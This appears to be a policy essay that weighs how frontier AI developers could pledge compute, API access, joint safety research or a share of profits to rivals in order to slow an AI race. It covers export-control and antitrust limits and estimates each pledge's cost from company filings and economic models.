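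How much a gift of chips matters depends on who receives it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000, and the other G7 countries 79,000 combined. A grant of 20,000 H100s would add a quarter to the stock of the other G7 countries but only 9 per cent to China's. If the chips came from the American stock, the grant to China would still reduce the American advantage from 4.7 times China's computing power to about 4.2 times. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a smaller lead makes the winner less careful.

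Dennis and colleagues consider it a drawback that moving compute away from leading developers may slow frontier progress. For a pledge meant to slow a race, this is an advantage, provided that the developer gives up chips it would otherwise use for its own training and the recipient doesn't use them to train a rival model.

With reserved API capacity, the recipient can only send queries to a model and receive answers. It can build products and do research this way, but it cannot inspect the weights and learns little about how to make such a system. The developer can slow the service down, refuse certain requests, offer an older model or end access immediately. Someone could misuse the model, for instance to plan a cyberattack, and a rival might collect the answers to train its own model. Abecassis and colleagues also warn that the country supplying a model could copy the sensitive data that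 foreign users send it. This risk alone might stop a defence ministry from using the capacity for anything important.

A developer can also share access by publishing a model's weights, but it then cannot withdraw the model or correct every copy if a safety problem emerges.

A developer can share its gains as money or as company shares that pay dividends. The recipient can spend the money on anything, and the payment does not leak any model or technique. The developer cannot take back what it has paid, but it can refuse to pay more. If the payment arrives during the race, the rival can use it to buy chips. A windfall clause mostly avoids this problem.

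When the recipient is a country, someone has to decide who in it gets the money. Dennis and colleagues point out that payments through a government raise worries about transparency and political interference, while payments straight to citizens leave a foreign company deciding how to allocate money inside the country. Payments can slow a race only if the government cares about them, because the government decides whether to race. A government concerned mainly with its army may not be swayed by payments to its citizens.

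### Safety research that rivals can do together

A research collaboration gives each side access to the other's staff, questions and results. Either side can leave, but it cannot take back what the other has learned, so the choice of topic matters a lot.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work in each of four research areas could make the most advanced AI more capable, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks, or give a partner a way to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. It concludes that rivals could more easily cooperate on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations. These are expert judgments, and the paper does not weigh how much good each kind of research would do.

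Verification does comparatively well because it confirms what one side has already claimed. A method for proving how much compute went into a training run probably does not help anyone train a better model. Verification can still expose secrets, since inspectors in a data centre might see how the owner protects it, and building checks into chips may require detailed knowledge of their design. A partner could also build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find faults. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

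Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They carry little risk when they record what everyone already knows. But states sometimes push for standards that favour their own companies, and a standard that described a laboratory's actual defences would help thieves.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for other purposes. A joint computer cluster built for safety experiments can also train models. Software for running tests is safer to share, and the British and Singaporean safety-testing packages, Inspect and Moonshot, are already used internationally.

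Methods for evaluating a model can also help improve it, because a good tester has to draw out the model's best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a prompt that raised scores on many tasks. Some developers have since built it into their products. A test of skill at cyberattacks may also reveal what the testers know about their own country's weaknesses. Tests for false or biased answers have fewer such problems.

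Some safety techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make models more useful. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they prefer. A developer that offers to share "safety research" without naming the topics may therefore end up offering some of its best product engineering.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses this precedent to argue that countries have a reason to share solutions to AI alignment, since no state benefits if its rival loses control of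 a superintelligent system.

Joint safety research might also reduce the distrust of a rival's competence in Tan's model, if each side could study the other's methods and became convinced that they worked. But it could also encourage racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high risk of disaster makes perpetual racing unstable, so research that lowered the risk might remove a reason for restraint. Verification research seems less likely to cause this problem, because it makes a rival's restraint easier to see without making it safer to race.

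American and Chinese researchers are already used to working together. Bucknall and colleagues report that the two countries produce more joint AI papers than any other pair, and that China has been the most frequent foreign partner in American AI safety research since 2017. However, most American AI safety papers have no foreign author.

### What developers offer now

The largest recent offer of access went to universities. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI announced free use of its frontier models for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions, arguing that the benefits should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-funded laboratories. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), access lasts through 2027, includes GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and lets each researcher invite four collaborators from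 the same institution. The programme opened to 10,000 people first.

A smaller programme gives API credits to people who study safety and the effects of AI on society. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* sets the limit at $1,000 per application, to spend within 12 months on any publicly available model. Applicants need a link to a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. The credits are a sum of money and don't guarantee a volume of use, so they fall short of reserved capacity. On the application page, OpenAI encourages applications from countries where it offers its API. According to Dennis and colleagues, China was not among them in January 2025, and Google and Anthropic did not serve it either.

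The nearest examples of sharing compute and collaborating on research are parts of the same $250 million initiative as the academic programme. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made $50 million of AI resources available to a group of universities and plans to support several US Department of Energy research projects. Neither commits a stated share of the company's chips. In 2023 OpenAI did promise a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, but to its own safety researchers, and whether it delivered is disputed. Dennis and colleagues' examples of pooled compute come from governments, including the American National AI Research Resource and its British counterpart, and most of these serve researchers in rich countries.

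OpenAI also provided the best-known example of shared gains when it capped investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. By January 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon this arrangement. Dennis and colleagues knew of no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to give away profits above a threshold. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests but does not require them to distribute anything.

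None of these programmes is aimed at competitors. They may do a lot for science and may win OpenAI loyal users, but a rival laboratory can't learn from them what it would receive if it came second.

### Which recipients could affect a race

| Recipient | What it may fear | Offer that addresses the fear | Likely effect on a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Military weakness, or an accident abroad | Joint work on verification and safety | Direct, if it believes the offer |
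| Competing company | Lost revenue, staff and investors | A share of the gains | Direct, but hard to arrange legally |
| Allied state | Dependence on a foreign supplier | Guaranteed access, or compute on its own soil | Indirect, by keeping it from starting a rival project |
| Poorer state | Missing out on growth | Money, cheap access, internet infrastructure | Small |
| Outside safety researchers | Having no models or compute to study | API credits and compute | Indirect, through better evidence about safety |

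Rival states are the most important recipients and the most difficult to make offers to. Dennis and colleagues consider a future in which the United States becomes extremely dominant in AI and offers its competitors limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests will survive. They add that a programme for competing states would face greater political and security obstacles than one for anyone else. Joint verification research is probably the easiest offer to begin with, because it gives away little and develops tools that a later agreement would need. It can help prepare for a bargain, but a bargain would also have to compensate the state that loses the race, which this research does not do.

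Most detailed proposals for strategic sharing are aimed at allies and countries outside the race. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) modelled a plan on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and dangerous models away from states that refuse to join. Recipients could choose among cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated capacity for running them, training for local staff, and cash. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, and the plan relies on this to make expulsion harmful to a member. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also uses access to chips as the reward, barring states from importing advanced ones until an international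 agency has certified their regulation.

Both plans share benefits to reward countries for accepting rules, whereas a pledge to a rival compensates the rival for losing the race. A company cannot carry out either plan alone, because only governments can threaten countries with exclusion. But it could contribute benefits, which would give governments more to offer.

Sharing with allies might also keep new competitors out of the race. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to pool their chips, researchers and data and build their own frontier models. If guaranteed access persuaded these countries not to enter, the race would stay smaller, which is safer in Gan's model. But Abecassis and colleagues reject access to other people's models because the owner can take it away.

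Offers to poorer countries are easier to justify as fairness than as a way to slow a race, since few of these countries could enter it. They also help companies win customers. Dennis and colleagues note that exporting American AI may secure market share against China. They also note that both governments now talk about sharing, the United States through a $100 million partnership and China through a governance initiative that names shared benefits as a principle. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, compare this to foreign aid and call it another form of soft-power rivalry, which puts pressure on poorer countries to choose a side. Sharing of this kind could add to the competition between the two powers.

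Outside safety researchers are not racing either, but they matter because a rival may believe their findings about a developer's system when it would not believe the developer's own. So which researchers get accounts, and whether they are free to publish, matters more than how many accounts there are. Researchers the rival trusts would be worth more than another thousand at friendly universities.

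### Five difficulties with any offer

Dennis and colleagues describe five challenges for benefit sharing, and a developer can use them to test an offer before announcing it.

The market might supply the benefit even without the offer. An American competitor can already buy access to most models, so a promise of reserved capacity would only make its supply more certain. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy access would gain more.

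Those who would have to pay for benefit sharing may refuse. Rich countries have long had a United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded it. Rivals will know of records like this when they judge an AI company's promise.

Sharing benefits may add to the risks of AI, by putting powerful systems within reach of people who would misuse them or by supplying a new competitor. Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarising the GovAI report, suggest that defensive applications, such as those that strengthen cybersecurity or detect pandemics early, carry fewer of these risks. Defensive applications may also suit a rival state that fears attack, although knowledge of software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

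A pledge to share benefits may also conflict with a government's other aims. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically. This is a problem for a pledge meant to take effect at the end of a race, because a government may tolerate it for years while little depends on it and then block delivery when the rival needs it.

Finally, a powerful party can use sharing for coercion, by first making others reliant on a benefit and then threatening to remove it.

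### Legal limits

Export controls restrict what an American developer can offer abroad, and they change often. The Carnegie Endowment (May 2025) described a rule that divided the world into three groups for the sale of the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced model weights. A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, most countries faced some, and those under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not receive American chips at all. The Trump administration was already planning to replace the rule before it came into force. By late 2026 the US government was licensing some chip sales to China. A developer that promises compute for five years may well face several sets of rules, so it should say what it will provide instead if the government refuses a licence.

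Other offers are subject to different controls. Researchers who work with foreign colleagues may have to check them against sanctions lists, and some software, such as encryption tools, needs permission to leave the country. If a developer gave a foreign rival shares instead of cash, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, might want to examine the transfer. General findings that a laboratory publishes openly are usually the easiest to share abroad.

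Competition law is the main obstacle to promises between companies in the same market. American and European law both prohibit agreements that unduly restrict competition, and the promises that worked best in the models look like such agreements. Two companies that promise each other 30 per cent of their winnings deliberately weaken their own incentives to compete, which the law is meant to prevent.

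Paying a competitor to hold back probably carries more antitrust risk. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that a drug company could face antitrust liability for paying rivals to delay their generic versions, even though it held a patent. Good intentions may not help much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court did not let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public.

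A promise that one company makes publicly, without asking its competitors for anything, is much safer legally than a mutual promise because there is no agreement, but it does less to slow the race. A windfall clause that takes effect only when every competitor has signed could again count as an agreement, even if the money goes to charity. Joint research faces fewer legal obstacles. Under a 1984 US statute, courts weigh the benefits of a research venture against any harm to competition, and partners who notify the authorities reduce the damages they might have to pay. To go further, companies would need their governments to approve the arrangement or change the law.

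### The charge that access creates dependence

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country without its own frontier models becomes dependent if it adopts American or Chinese systems and falls behind economically and militarily if it doesn't. A foreign supplier can copy the country's data, withhold the best versions, worsen the terms or cut off the service. Dennis and colleagues add that a broken promise can leave the recipient worse off than no promise, because it may have planned around the benefit and neglected the alternatives.

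O'Keefe has the opposite worry, that a country might accept rules in return for chips or model weights, then abandon the rules and keep the assets. The developer takes on this risk when it offers a benefit it can't withdraw, such as shipped chips. Offering one it can withdraw, such as reserved API capacity, shifts the risk to the recipient, who could lose access.

One reply is that most countries will depend on foreign AI whether or not anyone makes them a promise. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China another 15. A country that would otherwise buy access month by month loses nothing by also receiving a guarantee, so long as it keeps other options open. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that large customers could insist on better terms. For example, they say India, OpenAI's second-largest market, might demand the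 means to develop frontier systems locally as well as access to finished ones.

Published weights are another way for a country to avoid depending on a foreign company, since nobody can delete a copy it has already downloaded. Abecassis and colleagues think this is not enough. They estimate that open models are about three months behind the best closed ones in some capabilities and more than six months behind overall, and note that licences may forbid military use. They also expect security agencies to block the release of open models that become dangerous enough to matter. They propose the pooled project instead, in which a country would depend on partners who share control.

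Hardware might allow a compromise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes processors with built-in, adjustable controls. A developer could place its model on machines with these processors in another state's possession. That state could then use the model privately and permanently without seeing how it works, and the developer's safeguards would stay in place. If the controls could withstand a government's attempts to break them, this would address both Abecassis and colleagues' fear of a sudden cut-off and O'Keefe's fear that a recipient will take the weights.

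These replies work better for allies and poorer countries than for a rival. In Stafford and Trager's agreement, the threat to resume racing kept the leader to its word, and a state that stops its own research and relies on the leader's API gives up that threat. Even a permanent copy of a model would lose its value within a few years, because the leader would keep building better ones while the state that had stopped its research became less and less able to catch up.

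## Working out what the pledge costs the developer

Giving away chips that would otherwise stand idle costs a developer little more than the electricity to run them. Giving away the same chips while customers are waiting for them can cost several times what the developer paid. The figure that matters is the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best use the developer gives up. A developer can estimate it by adding five amounts and subtracting a sixth:

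- what it has to buy, rent or pay out to keep the pledge
- the sales it loses, if the pledged capacity would have served customers
- the cost of finishing its research later, if the capacity comes out of research
- the expected loss from secrets the recipient might learn
- the value of the freedom it gives up to change its plans
- less whatever it gains in return, such as research results, goodwill or a slower race

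A developer that lends a chip to a university can rent a replacement, serve fewer customers or do less research, but each chip has only one of these consequences. To avoid double counting, the developer should include only one of the first three amounts for each chip, then add the others. If the pledge pays out only in some circumstances, the developer should also multiply the cost by the chance that they arise, and discount payments due years ahead.

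The company figures differ in quality. Anthropic reported its own in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public, which it was still revising on 17 November, when it submitted *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI's figures are forecasts by its managers or estimates by outsiders. The costs of the pledges are calculated from these figures, with assumptions where no company has published a number.

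### One trillion tokens

Suppose a developer promises a rival one trillion output tokens (the tokens a model generates in its answers) over a year. OpenAI charges $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the promise is worth $20 million at list price. It would be worth $10 million with the newer GPT-6 Sol, which costs half as much, and $50 million with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. Anthropic charges the same price for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 as OpenAI does for Astra, according to *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026).

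The rival also has to send the model input tokens. If it sends three for every output token it gets back, the input adds $12 million to the $20 million for GPT-5.6 Sol's output. A developer that promises only "output tokens" should decide who pays for the input.

Tokens cost less to produce than to buy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so $20 million of tokens would cost about $2.9 million to produce. OpenAI's margin seems thinner. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI computing and spending, estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent about $4 billion running its models. At that ratio, the same tokens would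 cost about $13.3 million to produce. OpenAI's free users probably account for some of the difference, because they use chips without bringing in revenue. Both ratios are averages across subscriptions and API sales, so neither gives the cost of a particular token.

If the developer has chips to spare, the pledge costs between $3 million and $13 million, or less if it has already paid for the chips. If it is short of chips, the pledge costs the full $20 million, because the developer would have run the chips anyway and loses what customers would have paid for the answers. The $20 million figure is the better guide at present, because Anthropic told investors that demand for its models exceeds its compute, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects shortages to last for some time.

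Even $20 million is a small sum for these companies. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at about $17 billion, which works out at $7.7 million an hour. A trillion tokens is also less than it sounds. *OpenAI Turns AI's Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering* (Curry, 2026) describes a plan called Guaranteed Capacity that lets business customers reserve use of OpenAI's models for one to three years. The order form includes rates of a billion tokens a minute and higher. At a billion a minute, a customer would use a trillion tokens in under 17 hours.

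A developer that reserves capacity, rather than handing over a stock of tokens, has to keep room for the recipient even when the recipient is not using it. OpenAI's prices give some idea of what timing is worth. Creole Studios, a software firm, reports that Astra costs half the standard price when a request can wait and double when the customer wants a fast answer. A trillion output tokens would therefore list at $25 million, $50 million or $100 million, depending on how quickly the developer has to deliver them.

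A developer can also reserve capacity for a rival and charge for it. The rival is then sure of its supply, and the developer gives up only the freedom to sell that capacity to someone else. OpenAI gives customers on its plan a discount for committing for longer, so it evidently sees some value in predictable sales.

The pledge may hurt the developer more by exposing its secrets than by using up its chips. Another developer can train its own system on a model's answers, which is called distillation, and a trillion tokens of answers would make a large training set. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), although it also earns money from the developers who do it. Only the risk that the pledge adds matters here, and that risk is small if the rival can already buy the answers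 at list price.

### One per cent of the compute

The simplest way to cost a share of a developer's compute is to take the same share of its budget.

| Budget | Total | One per cent | Status of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $7.33 billion | $73 million | Reported |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | $188 million | Reported |
| Anthropic, contracts due in the following 12 months | $69.8 billion | $698 million | Contractual obligations, almost all for compute |
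| OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | $500 million | Company forecast |

The 2025 figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), and the other two Anthropic figures come from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the $50 billion forecast in court testimony.

Rental prices offer a check on these figures. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. One per cent of that is 17,000 chips, or about 149 million chip-hours a year. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour the pledge would cost $298 million a year, and at $3 an hour, $447 million. Actual rents depend on the chip, the length of the contract and how scarce chips are that month.

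Anthropic's contract to rent Nvidia chips from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI shows what a developer can pay for chips in bulk. Once all the chips are delivered, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, according to Tom's Hardware. One per cent of that is about $31 million a month, or $372 million a year. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice after March 2027, so Anthropic would be unwise to promise anyone five years' use of those particular chips.

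Owning is cheaper than renting if the developer keeps the machines busy for long enough. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and one per cent of that would cost $722 million to build and $17 million a year to run. If the building cost is spread over an assumed five years, without interest, the total is about $160 million a year. The budget figure of $500 million is much higher partly because OpenAI planned to add many chips during 2026, which would make one per cent of its compute cost more than it did at the start of the year.

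These are all direct expenses. The developer could lose far more if it diverts chips that serve paying customers. One per cent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 cost it about $90 million. Taking that much away from customers would have cut the capacity serving them by 3.8 per cent. If revenue had fallen in proportion, Anthropic would have lost about $610 million, nearly seven times what the chips cost.

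That is probably too high. A company that has to turn customers away would start with the least profitable, and it could raise its prices. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates that a one per cent rise in the price of tokens reduces purchases by only slightly more than one per cent in the short run. If that held for a single developer, the developer could sell 3.8 per cent fewer tokens at a higher price and lose hardly any revenue. But customers can switch to a competitor more easily than they can do without AI, so a company acting alone would probably lose more.

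Taking the chips from free users would cost Anthropic less. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at most $640 million on those users in the first half of the year, so $90 million would be about a seventh of that or more. The company would lose some goodwill and future subscribers, but no current revenue.

### How many days of research it costs

If the developer takes the chips from its research, that research will take longer. Gan gives a formula for the delay in the three-company model, where a company that keeps half its compute in capability research takes 18 months to finish.

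Gan assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months and that its research capacity rises with the square root of the compute research uses. If the company always gives research x per cent of its compute, its research capacity doubles every 12 months and in month t is proportional to √x × 2^(t/12).

Adding up that capacity from the start to month T gives a total proportional to √x × (2^(T/12) − 1). Better models also speed up research, but the speedup depends only on how capable they already are, so it affects every path equally and cancels out.

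Reaching the end point takes the same total whatever the share. At 50 per cent the total is √50 × (2^1.5 − 1), or √50 × 1.83. Setting the two totals equal and solving for T gives:

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x))

For a company that cuts research from 50 to 45 per cent of its compute, √(50/45) is 1.054, the bracket comes to 2.93, and T is about 18.6 months. Giving up a tenth of its research compute delays the company by 18 days. The delay is small because research with half as much compute still runs at 71 per cent of the pace, and because a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

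Gan's model also gives a rough estimate of the effect of a delay, since a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the commercial prize against any one rival by about 2.5. The last column below assumes that the other two companies keep research at 50 per cent.

| Research share | Months to finish | Delay | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | None | 33.3% |
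| 49% | 18.1 | 3 days | 33.1% |
| 45% | 18.6 | 18 days | 32.3% |
| 25% | 22.1 | 4.1 months | 26.9% |

If the prize is worth $100 billion, giving up one per cent of compute for the whole period costs the developer about $190 million in expected winnings. Giving up five per cent costs about $1 billion, and giving up half of its research costs $6.5 billion. If the prize were ten times as large, each loss would be too. If all three companies made the same cut, they would all finish later, but none would gain an advantage over the others.

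A pledge that lasts only for the first 12 months delays the developer less. By the same method, giving up one per cent of compute for that year delays the finish by about two days, because the developer has fewer chips at the start than it will have later.

The delay depends on inputs that nobody has measured. Gan calculates that moving one percentage point of compute out of research delays the developer by 0.11 months at the main settings. The delay is 0.08 months if research responds less to extra compute, 0.07 if the whole period lasts nine months, and 0.15 if it lasts three years. All of these are under five days. The value of those days is much less certain, because it depends on Gan's assumed reward for arriving early. Anthropic itself may place a higher value on avoiding delay. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company told investors that its business will lose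 to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Customers, research or safety

In a paper on allocating compute, Gan considers a similar question from a regulator's point of view. The regulator wants a company to do more safety research and can take the chips for it from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two options by how much service customers lose. Customers also lose service when capability research slows, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that are freed when the research is finished.

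When half the developer's compute goes to research, the pledged compute should come from serving customers if the chips can serve them again as soon as the pledge ends. If they can't, some should come from research. Above a research share of about 64 per cent, a small cut delays research so little that the developer loses less by cutting research in both cases. At Anthropic, at least 73 per cent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. That points towards cutting research, although free users and internal use may leave the research share below 64 per cent. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI's research share was about three quarters in 2024, above that threshold, and about half in 2025, below it.

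A developer adding up its own costs could reach the opposite conclusion in some quarters, because it counts lost revenue, while Gan counts lost services. But taking chips from customers doesn't slow the developer's own research, so rivals have no slowdown to respond to.

A developer would be tempted to take the chips from safety research, which brings in no revenue and does not usually hold up the next model, because it could then keep its pledge at almost no cost to itself. Gan's starting allocation gives safety 5 per cent of compute, so a pledge of 1 per cent of all compute would take a fifth of the safety share. With Gan's assumptions about how safety knowledge builds up, safety learning would slow by about 5 per cent, and by the end of 18 months the monthly risk of catastrophe would be about 8.5 per cent higher than otherwise.

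Outsiders would struggle to see this happen. Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and does not disclose how it divides them among training, research and customers. So a developer that wants credit for slowing down has to state both how much compute it will give and which of its current uses of compute will shrink.

### Ten researchers for a year

If a developer assigns ten researchers to a joint project with a rival for a year, and each costs $1 million in pay and overheads, their time costs the developer $10 million.

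They will also need compute. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and had about 5,300 employees in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is roughly $2.2 million a year per employee, or $22 million for ten. Researchers probably use more than the average employee. Compute may also come to matter more than pay as models take over more of the work. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September.

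Revenue per employee is a poor measure of the researchers' time, useful mainly as a reminder that their salaries understate what they are worth to the company. It was $6.6 million over the previous 12 months, or $66 million for ten people, but the company's revenue would not fall by that much if ten researchers worked on something else.

The expected cost of leaked secrets is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage. Suppose the project has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a technique that brings the partner one month closer to the finish. In Gan's contest between three companies, a rival's gain of one month lowers the developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to 32.5 per cent. With a prize of $100 billion, that is a loss of about $840 million, and a 1 per cent chance of it costs $8 million. This brings the cost of the whole project to about $40 million.

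If the chance of a leak is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $84 million, which is more than the combined cost of pay and compute. The two are equal at about 4 per cent. Nobody has good estimates of these chances, but a developer can use the calculation to compare topics. The chance might be well under 4 per cent for work on verifying how much compute went into a training run, but probably not for work on drawing out a model's best performance.

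Developers already accept some exposure of this kind. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and thezvi reads its share-sale documents to mean that it still stands by that promise but leaves any slowing of research to industry-wide agreement. Evaluators learn a good deal about a company's methods but, unlike a rival laboratory, do not compete with it.

### A share of the gains

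A promise to share future profits costs the developer nothing today but could cost a great deal later, so the developer has to use probabilities to estimate the cost. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) contains the most detailed payment schedule. It works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit, and the bands are defined relative to the size of the world economy.

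| Annual profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit within the band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output is roughly $120 trillion, a company owes nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it would owe nothing even if it had no costs. A company with a profit of $500 billion would pay $3.8 billion, less than one per cent of that profit.

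O'Keefe and colleagues work through a much larger case, in which a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent on the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20 per cent on the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

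To find the cost as of 2019, they assume a 1 per cent chance of such profits, equal payments every year from 2060 onwards, and a discount rate of 10 per cent. They get an expected cost of $649 million and compare it with the donations of Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, which gave $414 million that year. Their result requires multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, the usual method, gives about $1.08 billion, which is 2.6 times Gilead's donations rather than the 1.6 times they report.

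The probability of windfall profits affects the expected cost far more than this correction does. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected cost is $10.8 billion, and an earlier start date would raise it further. Bova and colleagues point out that firms give up little of their expected revenue by joining while a windfall remains unlikely. That made the clause cheap in 2019, but it is presumably more expensive for a company that now expects to build transformative AI within a few years.

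O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the expected cost also matters legally, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what it was expected to cost when managers agreed to it. They compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and eventually brought him over $5.3 billion. This argument weakens as the windfall becomes more likely.

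A promise large enough to matter in the models of racing would cost a developer far more than the windfall clause's schedule does at ordinary levels of profit. If a developer has a one-in-three chance of winning a $100 billion prize and intends to keep a promise to give away 30 per cent of it, it should expect to give away $10 billion, before discounting. Under the windfall clause, a company with $100 billion in annual profit would owe nothing.

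### Fixed amounts and percentages

AI companies add chips so quickly that a fixed pledge soon becomes a small share of their computing capacity. Suppose that at the end of 2023 a company the size of OpenAI had set aside 0.02 gigawatts for outsiders, a tenth of its capacity. The capacities up to 2025 come from Epoch AI's account of OpenAI's own reports. The 2027 capacity is Epoch AI's reading of an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts.

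| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | Fixed pledge as a share of capacity | What a 10% pledge would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 10% | 0.02 GW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 3.3% | 0.06 GW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.1% | 0.19 GW |
| 2027 (forecast) | 12 GW | 0.2% | 1.2 GW |

The pledge shrinks faster as a share of the total when measured in computing power rather than electricity, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those first two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million. A tenth of the original stock would have been only 0.6 per cent of the total by the end of 2025. OpenAI's 2023 promise to its safety researchers was for a fixed amount like this, since it excluded any compute the company secured later.

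A percentage pledge costs more as the developer's compute spending grows. OpenAI expected to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, so the cost of a one per cent pledge would have risen from about $167 million to $500 million in a year. Anthropic's spending also tripled between 2024 and 2025. A developer that can't accept an unlimited cost could cap its pledge at a fixed sum. With a cap of $1 billion, OpenAI would still pay the full one per cent in 2026. If its spending then tripled again, the cap would reduce the pledge to 0.67 per cent.

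A percentage pledge can also reveal how many chips a developer has, since anyone who receives exactly one per cent of them can multiply by a hundred. An independent auditor could confirm the percentage without publishing the amount, though this would take some extra work.

The price of an output token halved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, so a promise of a trillion tokens became half as expensive to keep, while a promise of $20 million in credits now buys twice as many tokens. If the developer promises tokens from whatever its best model is at the time, the price may not fall at all.

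A shrinking share can be better when the compute goes to safety research. Gan finds that this compute does more good early, because knowledge gained at the start reduces every later danger, and because customers give up less while the company has few chips and weaker models. A constant safety share of 15 per cent cuts the chance of catastrophe in the main case from 75 to 58 per cent. A share that starts above a third and then falls cuts it to 51 per cent, while customers give up the same amount overall. A fixed grant to safety researchers follows roughly that pattern if it is large to begin with. A rival that wants to be sure of keeping up should prefer a fixed percentage, because a shrinking share does not give it that assurance.

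### What comes back, and what the developer can no longer do

A developer can subtract its gains from the pledge's cost, but it should count only gains it would not have made without the pledge. Joint research produces results it can use, outside researchers find faults it would otherwise have had to look for itself, and some recipients of free tokens later become customers.

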